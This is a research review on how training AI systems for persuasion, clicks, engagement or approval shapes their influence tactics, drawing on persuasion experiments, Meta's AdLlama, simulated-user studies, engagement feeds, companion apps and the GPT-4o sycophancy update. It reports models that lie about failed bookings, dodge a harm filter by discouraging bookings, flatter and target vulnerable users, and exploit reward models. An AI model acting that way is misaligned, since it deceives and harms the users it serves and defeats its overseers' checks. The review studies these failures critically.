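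### The case for feeling

A compliment that helps sell a pushchair can also help sell car insurance, whereas a fact about the pushchair's brakes can't. The more products a system handles, the more this difference might matter.

The most relevant theory comes from *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make traits more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn a high score instead of just doing the task.

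*Physics of RL*, a simpler model that van der Weij commented on, suggests how this could happen. In each task, the system can use either reward-seeking or a task-specific skill. It increasingly uses whichever earns more reward, and both improve with practice. Some of what it learns in one task carries over to others. As the number of tasks grows, a strategy that carries over well benefits from practice in all of them, and with enough variety it can become dominant even if it starts out very rare. This requires the general strategy to have an advantage on average and to carry over at least as well as the task-specific skills.

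Neither work studied persuasion, so applying their results to emotional appeals is an inference. Suppose an assistant has a million training conversations, spread evenly over 100 products. It can practise compliments in all of them, but it has only 10,000 in which to learn which facts sell each product. With 1,000 products, it has only 1,000 conversations for each, but still a million for compliments. If compliments work about equally well for every product, adding products should make the assistant rely more on compliments and less on facts.

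Arguing is also a general skill. Finding the most relevant fact, comparing two products fairly and answering an objection help sell insurance as well as pushchairs, and a language model already knows many of the facts it needs. One reader of *Physics of RL* made a similar point about arithmetic, which probably carries over to many tasks without being reward-seeking. Varied training may therefore favour general skill at argument as much as general charm. Which it favours more depends on how well each carries over and how large its average advantage is, neither of which can be predicted from the theory.

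The evidence that general traits spread is also mixed. Apollo and OpenAI found that later in training, a model sided more with whatever it believed its grader wanted. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. This was one attempt on one model, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make models more reward-seeking.

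A developer could test the inference directly by training two copies of an assistant with the same reward and the same total number of conversations, one on ten products and the other on 1,000. The developer could then compare how often each copy uses emotional appeals for products that neither has seen.

### What the procedure predicts for different rewards

The table applies the procedure to four common rewards, assuming a typical assistant that starts out influencing people mostly through argument. These predictions are inferences from the formula and the evidence on people, so measurements on a particular system should override them.

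| Reward | Tactics it should favour most | Main reason | What could change the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in stated opinion, measured straight after a conversation | Arguments, true or false | The model already argues a lot, and the effect arrives before the second answer | Few useful facts on the favoured side |
| Approval rating after each reply | Compliments and agreement | Models already pay compliments often, and the rating follows at once | Raters who check whether the reply is correct |
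| Click or same-day purchase | Attention displacement, with argument for good products | Attention acts during the choice | A system that controls only a few words on the screen |
| Purchases over several months | Argument and repeated pairing | The reward includes effects that build up or arrive late | Too few customers to separate the effect from random variation |

The prediction for stated opinion is the safest, because all four estimates point the same way. The prediction for purchases over several months is the most speculative, because it assumes that pairing changes what people buy, and most experiments on choice have tested only a single exposure.

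## What models optimised for persuasion do

Researchers optimise language models for persuasion by prompting them with a strategy, using a reward model to select their replies, or training them with reinforcement learning. Only the last two are outcome training, but most of the evidence from real people comes from prompted models. As with the bookshop chatbots, this evidence shows what a model can do when instructed, but not what outcome training would produce.

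### Eight prompts and 707 political issues

The largest body of evidence comes from three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025. The experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 707 political issues and 19 language models, including the leading ones of spring 2025. Persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

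Each model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to present facts and evidence, tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values (moral reframing), or draw out the person's views before arguing (deep canvassing). The rest were to point out that similar people agreed, borrow techniques from parliamentary debate, or mix any of these.

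Prompting models to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt that specified no technique. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.4 points. Prompts to use moral reframing or deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt.

The researchers also counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. The correlation was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99 because there were so few prompts to compare.

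In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with newer models, which they also prompted to give information. These models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and out-persuaded elite competitive debaters, even after the debaters had practised against the AI. When the researchers made the models write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, claims fell to about 12 per conversation and the models' 4.1-point lead disappeared. People's ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation or felt understood.

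Training could still lead a model to use a strategy that worked poorly when prompted. The storytelling prompt tests how persuasive a model's stories already are, and a reward could improve them.

### Letting a reward model choose

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used their reward model to pick each reply from 12 or 20 candidates. This increased the persuasiveness of two open Llama models by 2.32 points. The smaller one, which can run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

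When the reward model chose their replies, the open models made 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation. This counts against the prediction that optimising for persuasion leads models to abandon argument. If warmth or flattery had been the easiest way to change opinions, the reward model could have picked friendlier replies with fewer facts. The four estimates also predict this increase when the reward is based on stated opinion.

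The extra claims probably explain only a small part of the gain. At 0.30 points each, 1.15 claims would add about 0.35 points, or 15% of the 2.32-point gain. That rate comes from comparing prompts, so it may not apply exactly to choosing between replies, but each extra claim would have to add almost seven times as much to account for the whole gain. The rest could come from better-chosen facts, clearer writing or a warmer tone. The researchers counted claims but not emotional tactics, so their results show that replies still contained arguments after optimisation, but don't rule out that emotional appeals were added too.

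The reward model's choice was also limited, because all the candidates at each turn came from the same prompt. It could pick the most factual of twelve stories, but it couldn't switch from a storytelling prompt to one that asked for evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues think a reward model that also chose between prompts would probably persuade better. Since the information prompt worked best on average, such a reward model might favour argument even more.

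The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, in this case about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This had no detectable effect on persuasion (0.26 points). None of the three experiments used reinforcement learning to update a language model, so they can't show what effect many rounds of reward would have.

### False claims as a by-product

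An AI fact-checker, whose scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. Greater persuasion came with a loss of accuracy of varying size. Selection by the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. The information prompt lowered accuracy much more in some models. With that prompt, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts.

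Models also made more claims in the conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, averaging 22.1 compared with 5.6 across all conversations. In those conversations, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% overall. This works out to roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information, it persuaded people no better than when asked for facts. This is a fairly weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. But across all conditions, the number of false claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to produce many facts produces less reliable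 ones.

A reward for changing opinions gives a model no reason to avoid false claims, and listeners do little to discourage them. In the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones. Unless the developer also rewards accuracy, a system can therefore rely on argument and still leave people badly misinformed.

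### From opinions to petitions

People often try to change someone's opinion in order to get them to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. Language models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. A control group talked with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

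The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The researchers chose all the strategies and put them in prompts, so no reward shaped what the models did. The second experiment compared eight of these strategies.

| Strategy | What the prompt told the model to do |
|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images and talk of injustice |
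| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention, then to a pledge |
| Anticipated regret | Get the person to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing |
| Issue information | Give facts and expert findings about the problem |
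| Impact information | Give evidence of what one person's action achieves |
| Combined | Use any or none of the above, adapting to the conversation |

The combined prompt raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by implementation intentions at 21.2 and commitment escalation at 20.6. Issue information raised it the least, by 16.2. The other four strategies, including emotional activation and impact information, averaged about 19 if the groups were equal in size.

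With around 1,000 people per strategy, the difference between any two has a margin of error of up to about 4 points. The combined prompt clearly beat issue information, but its lead over implementation intentions could be chance. Even the weakest of the eight strategies had about two-thirds of the effect of the strongest, which suggests that much of the effect came from something they shared, such as spending a few minutes with a model that is trying to get a signature.

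People who had talked with the combined version gave above-average ratings to nearly all the experiences the separate strategies are meant to produce, such as feeling moved or having a plan. The model therefore seems to have mixed strategies instead of relying on one. The ratings can't show which strategies got people to sign.

Several of these strategies are hard to describe as argument, but they aren't pairing or mood induction either. Asking for a series of increasingly large pledges works by making people want to be consistent, and would probably work just as well for a badly drafted petition. Asking people to plan when they will sign is closest to attention displacement, because they may stop considering whether to sign at all. Outrage at an injustice is different because it is a feeling about the cause itself, and the facts may justify it. An auditor who looked only for compliments,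 jokes and pleasant pictures would miss the pledges and the plans.

### Why opinions and actions came apart

Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much a strategy changed people's support for a petition and how much it increased signing. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, the standard 95% confidence intervals are wide (about −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79), so a moderate relationship is still possible.

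The results for information are more convincing. In the first experiment, prompts for information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other prompts, but signing rose by about the same amount with both (12 and 13 points). In the second, issue information was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. How much people said they had learned correlated strongly with the change in their attitudes (0.87 and 0.85) but weakly and negatively with the change in signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

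The difference probably reflects who had room to change. Attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. More facts will do little to change the attitude of someone who already thinks that farmers mistreat pigs, but that person may never have got round to signing anything. Rewarding a system for changed opinions therefore encourages it to inform people who aren't yet convinced, while rewarding it for signatures encourages it to press existing supporters to sign.

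The formula for outcome training gives a rough estimate of how much training could increase the use of commitment escalation. Suppose a model starts out using commitment escalation in 5% of conversations and issue information in the rest. If each signature gives a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.044 higher for commitment escalation. With β at 0.02, its use would grow to about 32% of conversations. Nobody in these experiments trained a model on signatures, so this is a prediction from prompted results, and the 4.4-point difference behind it is uncertain.

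### Out-raising professional fundraisers

The comparison with canvassers seems to support the opposite conclusion. After their debating experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues ran one on real donations. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to use the impact information strategy from the petition experiments, explaining what individual donations to Save the Children achieve. They compared it with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. After a text conversation, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

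Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the canvassers raised them by 6.6%. The difference was 14.7 percentage points (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1), or about 15p per person. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. When the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

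The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the donation experiment compared a model with people, whereas the petition experiments compared strategies used by the same models. Claude could have beaten the canvassers with any of the eight strategies, and might have raised even more with the combined prompt. The canvassers also worked in text, where a model's speed gives it an advantage, and couldn't use prepared replies because the researchers had disabled pasting.

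The kind of information may matter as well. Facts about child poverty give people reason to believe there is a problem, but those who already care about children may still doubt that £1 does any good. Impact information answers that doubt by telling them what £1 buys, which gives them a reason to donate it. This would explain how information can do little to increase signatures but much to increase donations. The petition results support this explanation only modestly, since impact information was one of the four strategies in the middle of the ranking.

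Claude may also have done more than inform. People rated it above the canvassers on all seven experiences that the different strategies aim to produce. The biggest differences were for having a plan to act (15.0 points out of 100) and making commitments (12.6), ahead of learning about impact (10.3). Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these ratings may just reflect a general sense of having been convinced. But a model told to give information could easily finish by asking for a pledge, and pledges worked well in the petition experiments. Labelling the tactics in the transcripts would help show whether this happened. A more decisive test would randomly assign the same model one of the eight strategies in each conversation, with the same charity and real donations.

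### Systems that learned which strategy to use

A few research systems have learned their strategy from outcomes instead of being given it in a prompt. Most use reinforcement learning to train a selector, a small model that picks a strategy from a fixed list at each turn. A separate language model then writes a message that uses it. Because reinforcement learning trains only the selector, these systems can't discover a tactic that isn't on the list.

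Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *DiPS*, built a selector that chooses how to persuade people to leave their homes during a wildfire. The styles it chose from were based on how operators had talked to particular residents, such as Bob, who doesn't want to stop working, and Ross, whose van has broken down with elderly passengers inside. The selector learned from recorded role-plays in which volunteers played the operator and experimenters played the residents, so nobody in the training conversations was deciding whether to flee a real fire. The reward was 1 if the resident agreed to leave and 0 otherwise.

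When other people played the residents, the system convinced 44 out of 54, compared with 42 out of 54 for the same language model without a selector. In an improved simulation with AI residents, it succeeded 92% of the time against 88%, again a difference of two conversations. A fixed style that ignored who the resident was succeeded only 51% of the time, so a bad choice of style greatly reduced success, even though a learned choice added little.

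Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the selector chose each style, so it is unclear whether it learned to reassure people or to inform them. But the failures suggest that practical help mattered. Human operators in earlier role-plays convinced Ross in 27 of 29 conversations, and in one of these the operator promptly sent a van. The AI operators convinced him in 9 of 18, and in one failure the AI told him that no vehicle could come. Charm could not have made up for that, because his passengers were in wheelchairs.

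The researchers also told the simulation's AI residents to agree once the operator had dealt with their concerns, so the simulation rewarded relevant replies almost by definition. A selector trained with these residents would learn that addressing concerns works, even if real people responded better to something else.

*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) describes a system trained to choose among 27 strategies for requesting donations, including logical appeals, appeals to the charity's credibility and praise for the donor. A language model played the donor. The reward came from models fitted to PersuasionForGood, a collection of 1,017 conversations in which one real person asked another to give to Save the Children, so real donors influenced the reward only indirectly. The reward models explained only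 about 16% of the variation in how much people gave and about 1% of the variation in whether they agreed to give.

Some people in the real conversations agreed to donate and then didn't, so Zeng and colleagues added a penalty for changes of mind to the reward. The trained system then had fewer predicted reversals and slightly higher predicted donations. They do not report which strategies the system came to use most, and they scored it with the same kind of predicted rewards, not with new donors.

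A selector could learn little from the human conversations themselves. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) analysed strategies across all 1,017 conversations and found that they predicted donations poorly. The clearest result was that attempts to make people feel guilty were associated with worse outcomes. Guilt may not be the cause, because persuaders may turn to it when someone is already refusing. Either way, a selector trained on these records would learn to avoid guilt. An earlier analysis of 252 of the conversations tested ten strategies and found a significant link only for information about donating. But ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one such result even if no strategy matters.

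The clearest case of a system learning to use emotion is in negotiation. In *EmoDistill*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a selector to choose one of 28 emotions, such as anger or fear, at each turn. The training data came entirely from language models bargaining with each other, and the reward depended on whether the system reached a deal and on what terms.

In talks about repaying a debt, the system scored 5 out of 100 with a neutral tone and 64 with the learned choice of emotion. Choosing emotions at random scored 41, so about 60% of the improvement came from using any emotion at all. In negotiations over hospital waiting times, however, the learned choice lowered the score from 35 with a neutral tone to zero, and in disaster rescue the score fell from 15 to 5. Each score comes from only 20 scenarios, so smaller differences mean little. *EvoEmo* (2025) reports that emotional strategies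 developed by an evolutionary method improved price negotiation, again between language models.

Long and colleagues then trained the model that writes the messages, first to imitate good examples and then through a form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The reward came from another language model, which was instructed to favour specific demands backed by real leverage and to mark down messages that were too empathetic. In tests between language models, emotions helped the finished system in debt talks, where it scored 72 with them and 38 when trained without them. In disaster rescue, the version with emotions did worse, scoring 30 against 64 for the version without.

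How well the system did also depended heavily on which model it was trying to persuade. After training on debt talks, it scored 69 against both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, two large models not used in its training, but only 13 against the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. A person differs from all three models far more than they differ from one another, so these scores are a poor guide to how well the same emotions would work on a human debtor.

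## What systems trained on clicks, engagement and approval do

Commercial developers mostly reward their systems for clicks, time spent or thumbs-up ratings, so any influence on people's choices is often a side effect of that training. A system may also play on people's feelings because a designer planned it or someone asked for it in the prompt. In products already on the market, outsiders often can't tell whether the cause is training, design or the prompt.

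### Facebook ads rewarded for clicks

Meta's AdLlama is the most direct case, because Meta trained it on real clicks and then tested it on Facebook users. Jiang and colleagues trained its reward model on about 7 million pairs of human-written ads, each with at least 2,000 views. On pairs not used in training, the reward model picked the ad with the higher click rate about 57% of the time.

That is only slightly better than tossing a coin, but the records are noisy. If two equally good ads have a true click rate of 3% and 2,000 views each, chance will typically separate them by around half a percentage point. Some of the "better" ads were probably lucky, and no reward model could have predicted that. A reward model that is only slightly better than chance can also change a model's behaviour when training applies it to a very large number of ads.

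Training reliably raised the scores the reward model gave AdLlama's ads, but after a while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues thought AdLlama was probably exploiting flaws in the reward model. They chose a saved version by checking the ads against a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human judgements.

The trial covered 34,849 advertisers in the US for ten weeks in early 2024. Each advertiser received suggestions either from AdLlama or from a model trained only to imitate good ads. AdLlama raised the click rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%. The 95% interval for that gain runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so AdLlama probably increased clicks, but the size of the increase is unclear.

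Some of the extra clicks may have come from the number of ad versions rather than better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which gave Meta's delivery system more to choose from, and that system favours the versions that perform best.

Neither the paper nor its supplement analyses how AdLlama's wording differed from the imitating model's, so the most direct case leaves the main question unanswered. AdLlama may have learned to describe products more clearly, or to flatter, tease or alarm readers. The imitating model's training examples came from instructions that included "focus selling point" and "empathize", so AdLlama could have built on existing tendencies of either kind. The KL and length penalties discouraged it from moving far from those tendencies, and advertisers could reject any suggestion they disliked.

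Rewarding clicks instead of purchases may also have mattered. A teasing line that leaves out the price of a pushchair might win many clicks but sell very few pushchairs. Meta could find out what changed fairly cheaply by having both models rewrite the same 1,000 ads and labelling the tactics they use.

### Chatbots rewarded by simulated users

Williams and Carroll examined what their models learned to write. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these examples, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

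Within a few rounds, the model had learned harmful tactics in all four of the settings they tried.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or theft | Praise the wish and leave out the harms | Flattery, mixed with bad arguments |
| Booking a trip, show or table | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim success, avoid mentioning the error, or talk the user out of booking | Lies, omissions and weak arguments |
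| Advice on a risky action | The user going ahead and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks | One-sided argument |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views | Flattery through agreement |

Much of the influence these systems have on users comes from false or missing information. Even a lie about a flight booking counts as argument rather than an appeal to feeling, although the user may not be able to check it until they reach the airport.

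The therapy conversations come closest to influence through feeling. In one, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards wonders whether to take medicines from work and sell them to buy more. The trained model calls her plan clever, tells her it is proud of her and suggests how to avoid getting caught. The praise may feel good, but it is about her decision, so it is flattery and not mood induction. The reply also contains arguments, including the claim that she would only be borrowing the medicines.

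None of the four settings produced pairing or a clear case of mood induction. The results fit the prediction that approval ratings favour compliments and agreement, but the researchers had designed many of the simulated users to reward that behaviour.

Problematic behaviour also increased when Williams and Carroll repeated the training with Google's Gemma 2 models, including a larger one with 27 billion parameters.

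### How the model found vulnerable users

Williams and Carroll also tested the therapy setting with a mix of vulnerable users, who gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and others who preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and the others sound advice.

The model could easily tell vulnerable users from others because it was given a note about each user, which described the vulnerable ones as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The researchers then tried other clues, with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users. In one version, the only clue was that the vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described people as gullible. Williams and Carroll suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the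 model more careful.

In another version, the model had to work out from the conversation alone which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with everyone else. Targeting can therefore also hurt people who would not have rewarded the harmful reply.

### Safety training and filters

Williams and Carroll tried two ways of preventing this. In one, they mixed examples from standard safety datasets into the training data, making up as much as 75% of it in some runs, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), which made the model look safer than it was.

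The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the model still learned harmful behaviour from the conversations that passed the filter, even though most of them were harmless or borderline.

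In the booking setting, filtering could stop the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The filter often missed this, even though the researchers had instructed it to treat hiding errors as deceptive. Users still gave poor ratings when they heard about a failed booking, so training still rewarded the model for avoiding the subject.

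The model was small and the setting artificial, but the result suggests that fact-checking may not be enough. Banning false claims removes one way to earn the reward but doesn't change the reward, so training may then favour tactics that contain nothing false, including omissions and appeals to feeling.

Reading the model's reasoning might not have helped much either. When Williams and Carroll had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

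### What simulated users cannot show

These experiments show that training can produce manipulation, but not how often it would with real people. They were also unrealistic in some ways, since the booking tool always failed and users who took a risky action always had a good experience afterwards. Williams and Carroll reply that a small minority of real users probably do reward flattery or fail to notice lies, and that the model learned to target such users even when they made up only 2% of the total. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about factual and coding questions.

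This reply works well for flattery and lies. It works less well for mood and pairing, because there is little reason to think that a language model playing a shopper would, as a person might, give higher ratings after a joke or come to like a pushchair after seeing it pictured with happy families.

The assistant also replied only once or twice in each conversation. Williams and Carroll tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was unstable and produced no more harmful behaviour than the shorter conversations did. Pairing usually builds up over repeated encounters, so it had almost no chance to appear in these experiments. Its absence is therefore weak evidence of what a companion app would learn from months of conversations with the same person.

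### Steering choices without words

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained systems to steer people's choices, then tested them on real people. The systems used only small wins, shapes on a screen and payments, with no language.

The researchers first recorded how people played a simple game and trained a neural network to predict each player's next choice. They then used reinforcement learning to train another network, the adversary, to steer those predicted choices. Finally, new volunteers played against the adversary.

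In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw whether each choice had won them a cent. Before each choice, an adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 wins to each square, but it earned a reward only when the player picked one particular square, the target. The 157 volunteers chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect when both squares have equal wins.

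Simulations show that the adversary assigned wins to the target square early on, so that players settled on it. It then used up the other square's wins when players were unlikely to choose that square. If a player did try the other square, the adversary briefly assigned wins to the target more often to draw the player back.

Another game tested self-control. Players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared, and it had no information about how a particular player was doing. It spread them through the game but put more of them towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes appeared at random.

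In the last game, which was about trust, a player could invest money with the adversary in each of ten rounds. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. When the researchers rewarded the adversary for its own earnings, it paid back generously at first to win the player's trust, then much less, and nothing in the final round. When they used the same training method but rewarded an adversary for equal earnings, it paid back more and the gap between the two sides' earnings shrank.

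Pairing, mood and attention only partly explain people's choices in these games. Players also learned from real wins and losses, and reasonably concluded that the target square won more often. They were wrong because the adversary controlled which wins they found. A shop could similarly offer a parent the same number of discount vouchers for two brands of nappies, but send those for the brand it doesn't favour just after she has stocked up. An auditor should therefore check when the shop offers discounts, as well as what it says and shows.

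Training wasn't necessary to get an effect this large. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe a competition based on the same two-option game, with 3,521 participants. Their entry, designed by hand, made the target pay out in an easily noticed pattern and broke the pattern whenever a player tried the other option. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as with the learned adversary. The steering also cost them money. Players who divided their choices fairly evenly got 28 wins on average, compared with 24.6 for everyone else.

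With training, nobody has to think of the trick. The hand-designed system was based on a theory that people are drawn to regular patterns, while the learned adversary was trained with only records of choices and a reward. A company could end up steering its customers this way without anyone planning it.

Dezfouli and colleagues' results also help in judging experiments on simulated users. Their adversary got the predictive network to choose the target 76.4% of the time and did only a little worse with real people, at 70%. However, the predictive network had learned from the choices of 484 people, while Williams and Carroll's simulated users were language models following a prompt. Tactics learned in simulation can evidently work on real people when the simulation is based on good data, at least when the choice is between only two squares.

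### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies have trained systems on behaviour for years. In 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet, retweeting it or spending at least two minutes on it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested what this algorithm favoured. They collected the first ten tweets it would have shown each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users rated both sets in mixed order.

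The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations), anxiety (0.23) and sadness (0.22). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also reported feeling angrier after reading them, by 0.27 standard deviations overall and 0.37 for political tweets. They reported feeling slightly happier too (0.12), so the algorithm seems to have favoured emotional tweets in general, and angry ones most.

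Readers' anger rose, which Milli and colleagues had not expected. Companies test their algorithms partly on whether people keep coming back, so the researchers had thought readers would feel happier and less angry.

The comparison with recent tweets partly rules out the possibility that the algorithm was just giving people what they wanted, because the recent tweets came from accounts the same users had chosen to follow. The users' own opinions are more informative. They wanted to see the algorithm's choices slightly more than the recent tweets overall (0.06), but wanted its political choices less (−0.18). Twitter's internal tests had nevertheless found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

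In an exploratory analysis, the researchers re-ranked each user's 20 or so tweets by how much the user wanted to see them. The resulting feed was less angry and hostile, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. The pool of tweets was small, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them, so a platform with more posts to choose from might get a different result.

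Training almost certainly contributed to the anger here. Twitter's engineers chose which kinds of engagement to predict, and the system learned from users' behaviour which tweets produced them. The algorithm could therefore promote anger without the engineers wanting it to. This is the clearest evidence from a deployed product that rewarding engagement favours emotional material, though the system was selecting tweets that people had written, not learning to write them.

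The audit is less informative about influence on choices, since emotional posts can keep people reading a feed without changing how they vote. An angry tweet can also contain a good argument, and some anger is justified. Milli and colleagues measured reactions to individual tweets, not lasting changes in what people believed. They cite experiments by Guess and colleagues in which altering Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months had no significant effect on hostility between political camps.

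### Companion apps and goodbyes

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from an AI character. Many earn more from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases the longer people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what the apps do when a user says goodbye.

In three sets of real chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in between 11% and 23% of conversations, and the share was higher in longer ones. A goodbye is a clear signal to the app that the user is about to leave.

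The researchers tested how six popular apps, including Replika, Chai and Character.ai, responded to 1,200 goodbyes. GPT-4o wrote the users' messages, saying goodbye after a short chat. In 37% of cases, the app's next message used at least one of six emotional tactics to keep the user from leaving. Some messages appealed to guilt about leaving so soon, and others to curiosity, for example by offering to show a selfie.

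De Freitas and colleagues then tested such messages on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The messages increased engagement after people said goodbye by as much as 14 times. People presumably do little in a chat after saying goodbye, so even a 14-fold increase might mean only a few extra messages.

The messages worked through curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. Curiosity is similar to attention displacement, because someone who wonders about a selfie may stop thinking about why she wanted to leave. Anger kept people in the chat even though they disliked the message. A system rewarded for the number of messages would receive the same reward for an irritated reply as for an affectionate one.

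The tactics also had drawbacks for the companies. People who saw them felt more manipulated and were more inclined to stop using the app and speak badly of it, especially when the messages were needy or coercive. A reward based on the next few minutes would therefore favour messages that might drive people away over the following months.

None of this shows that training on engagement produced the tactics. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that companies may have built them in, and the companies have a financial reason to do so. But a character might also be clingy because someone wrote its instructions that way, and users write many of the characters on Character.ai. Language models could also have learned the habit from human conversation, where "leaving already?" is a normal thing to say to a friend. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need the apps' prompts and versions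 of the same model from before and after any training on engagement.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI said publicly that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. An assistant that makes an angry person angrier just before she decides whether to resign is influencing her decision through feeling, even if it also offers arguments.

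OpenAI thinks training was at least partly responsible for GPT‑4o's sycophancy. Besides the reward for thumbs-up ratings, the update included better use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked helpful by itself. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

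This is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. OpenAI did not report training a version of the update without the thumbs-up reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that reward mattered. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases. Still, OpenAI had little to gain by blaming its own training, and its account matches what Williams and Carroll found in 2024 with simulated users.

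Before the launch, OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead. User ratings were unlikely to reveal the problem, because the model had learned to earn good ratings.

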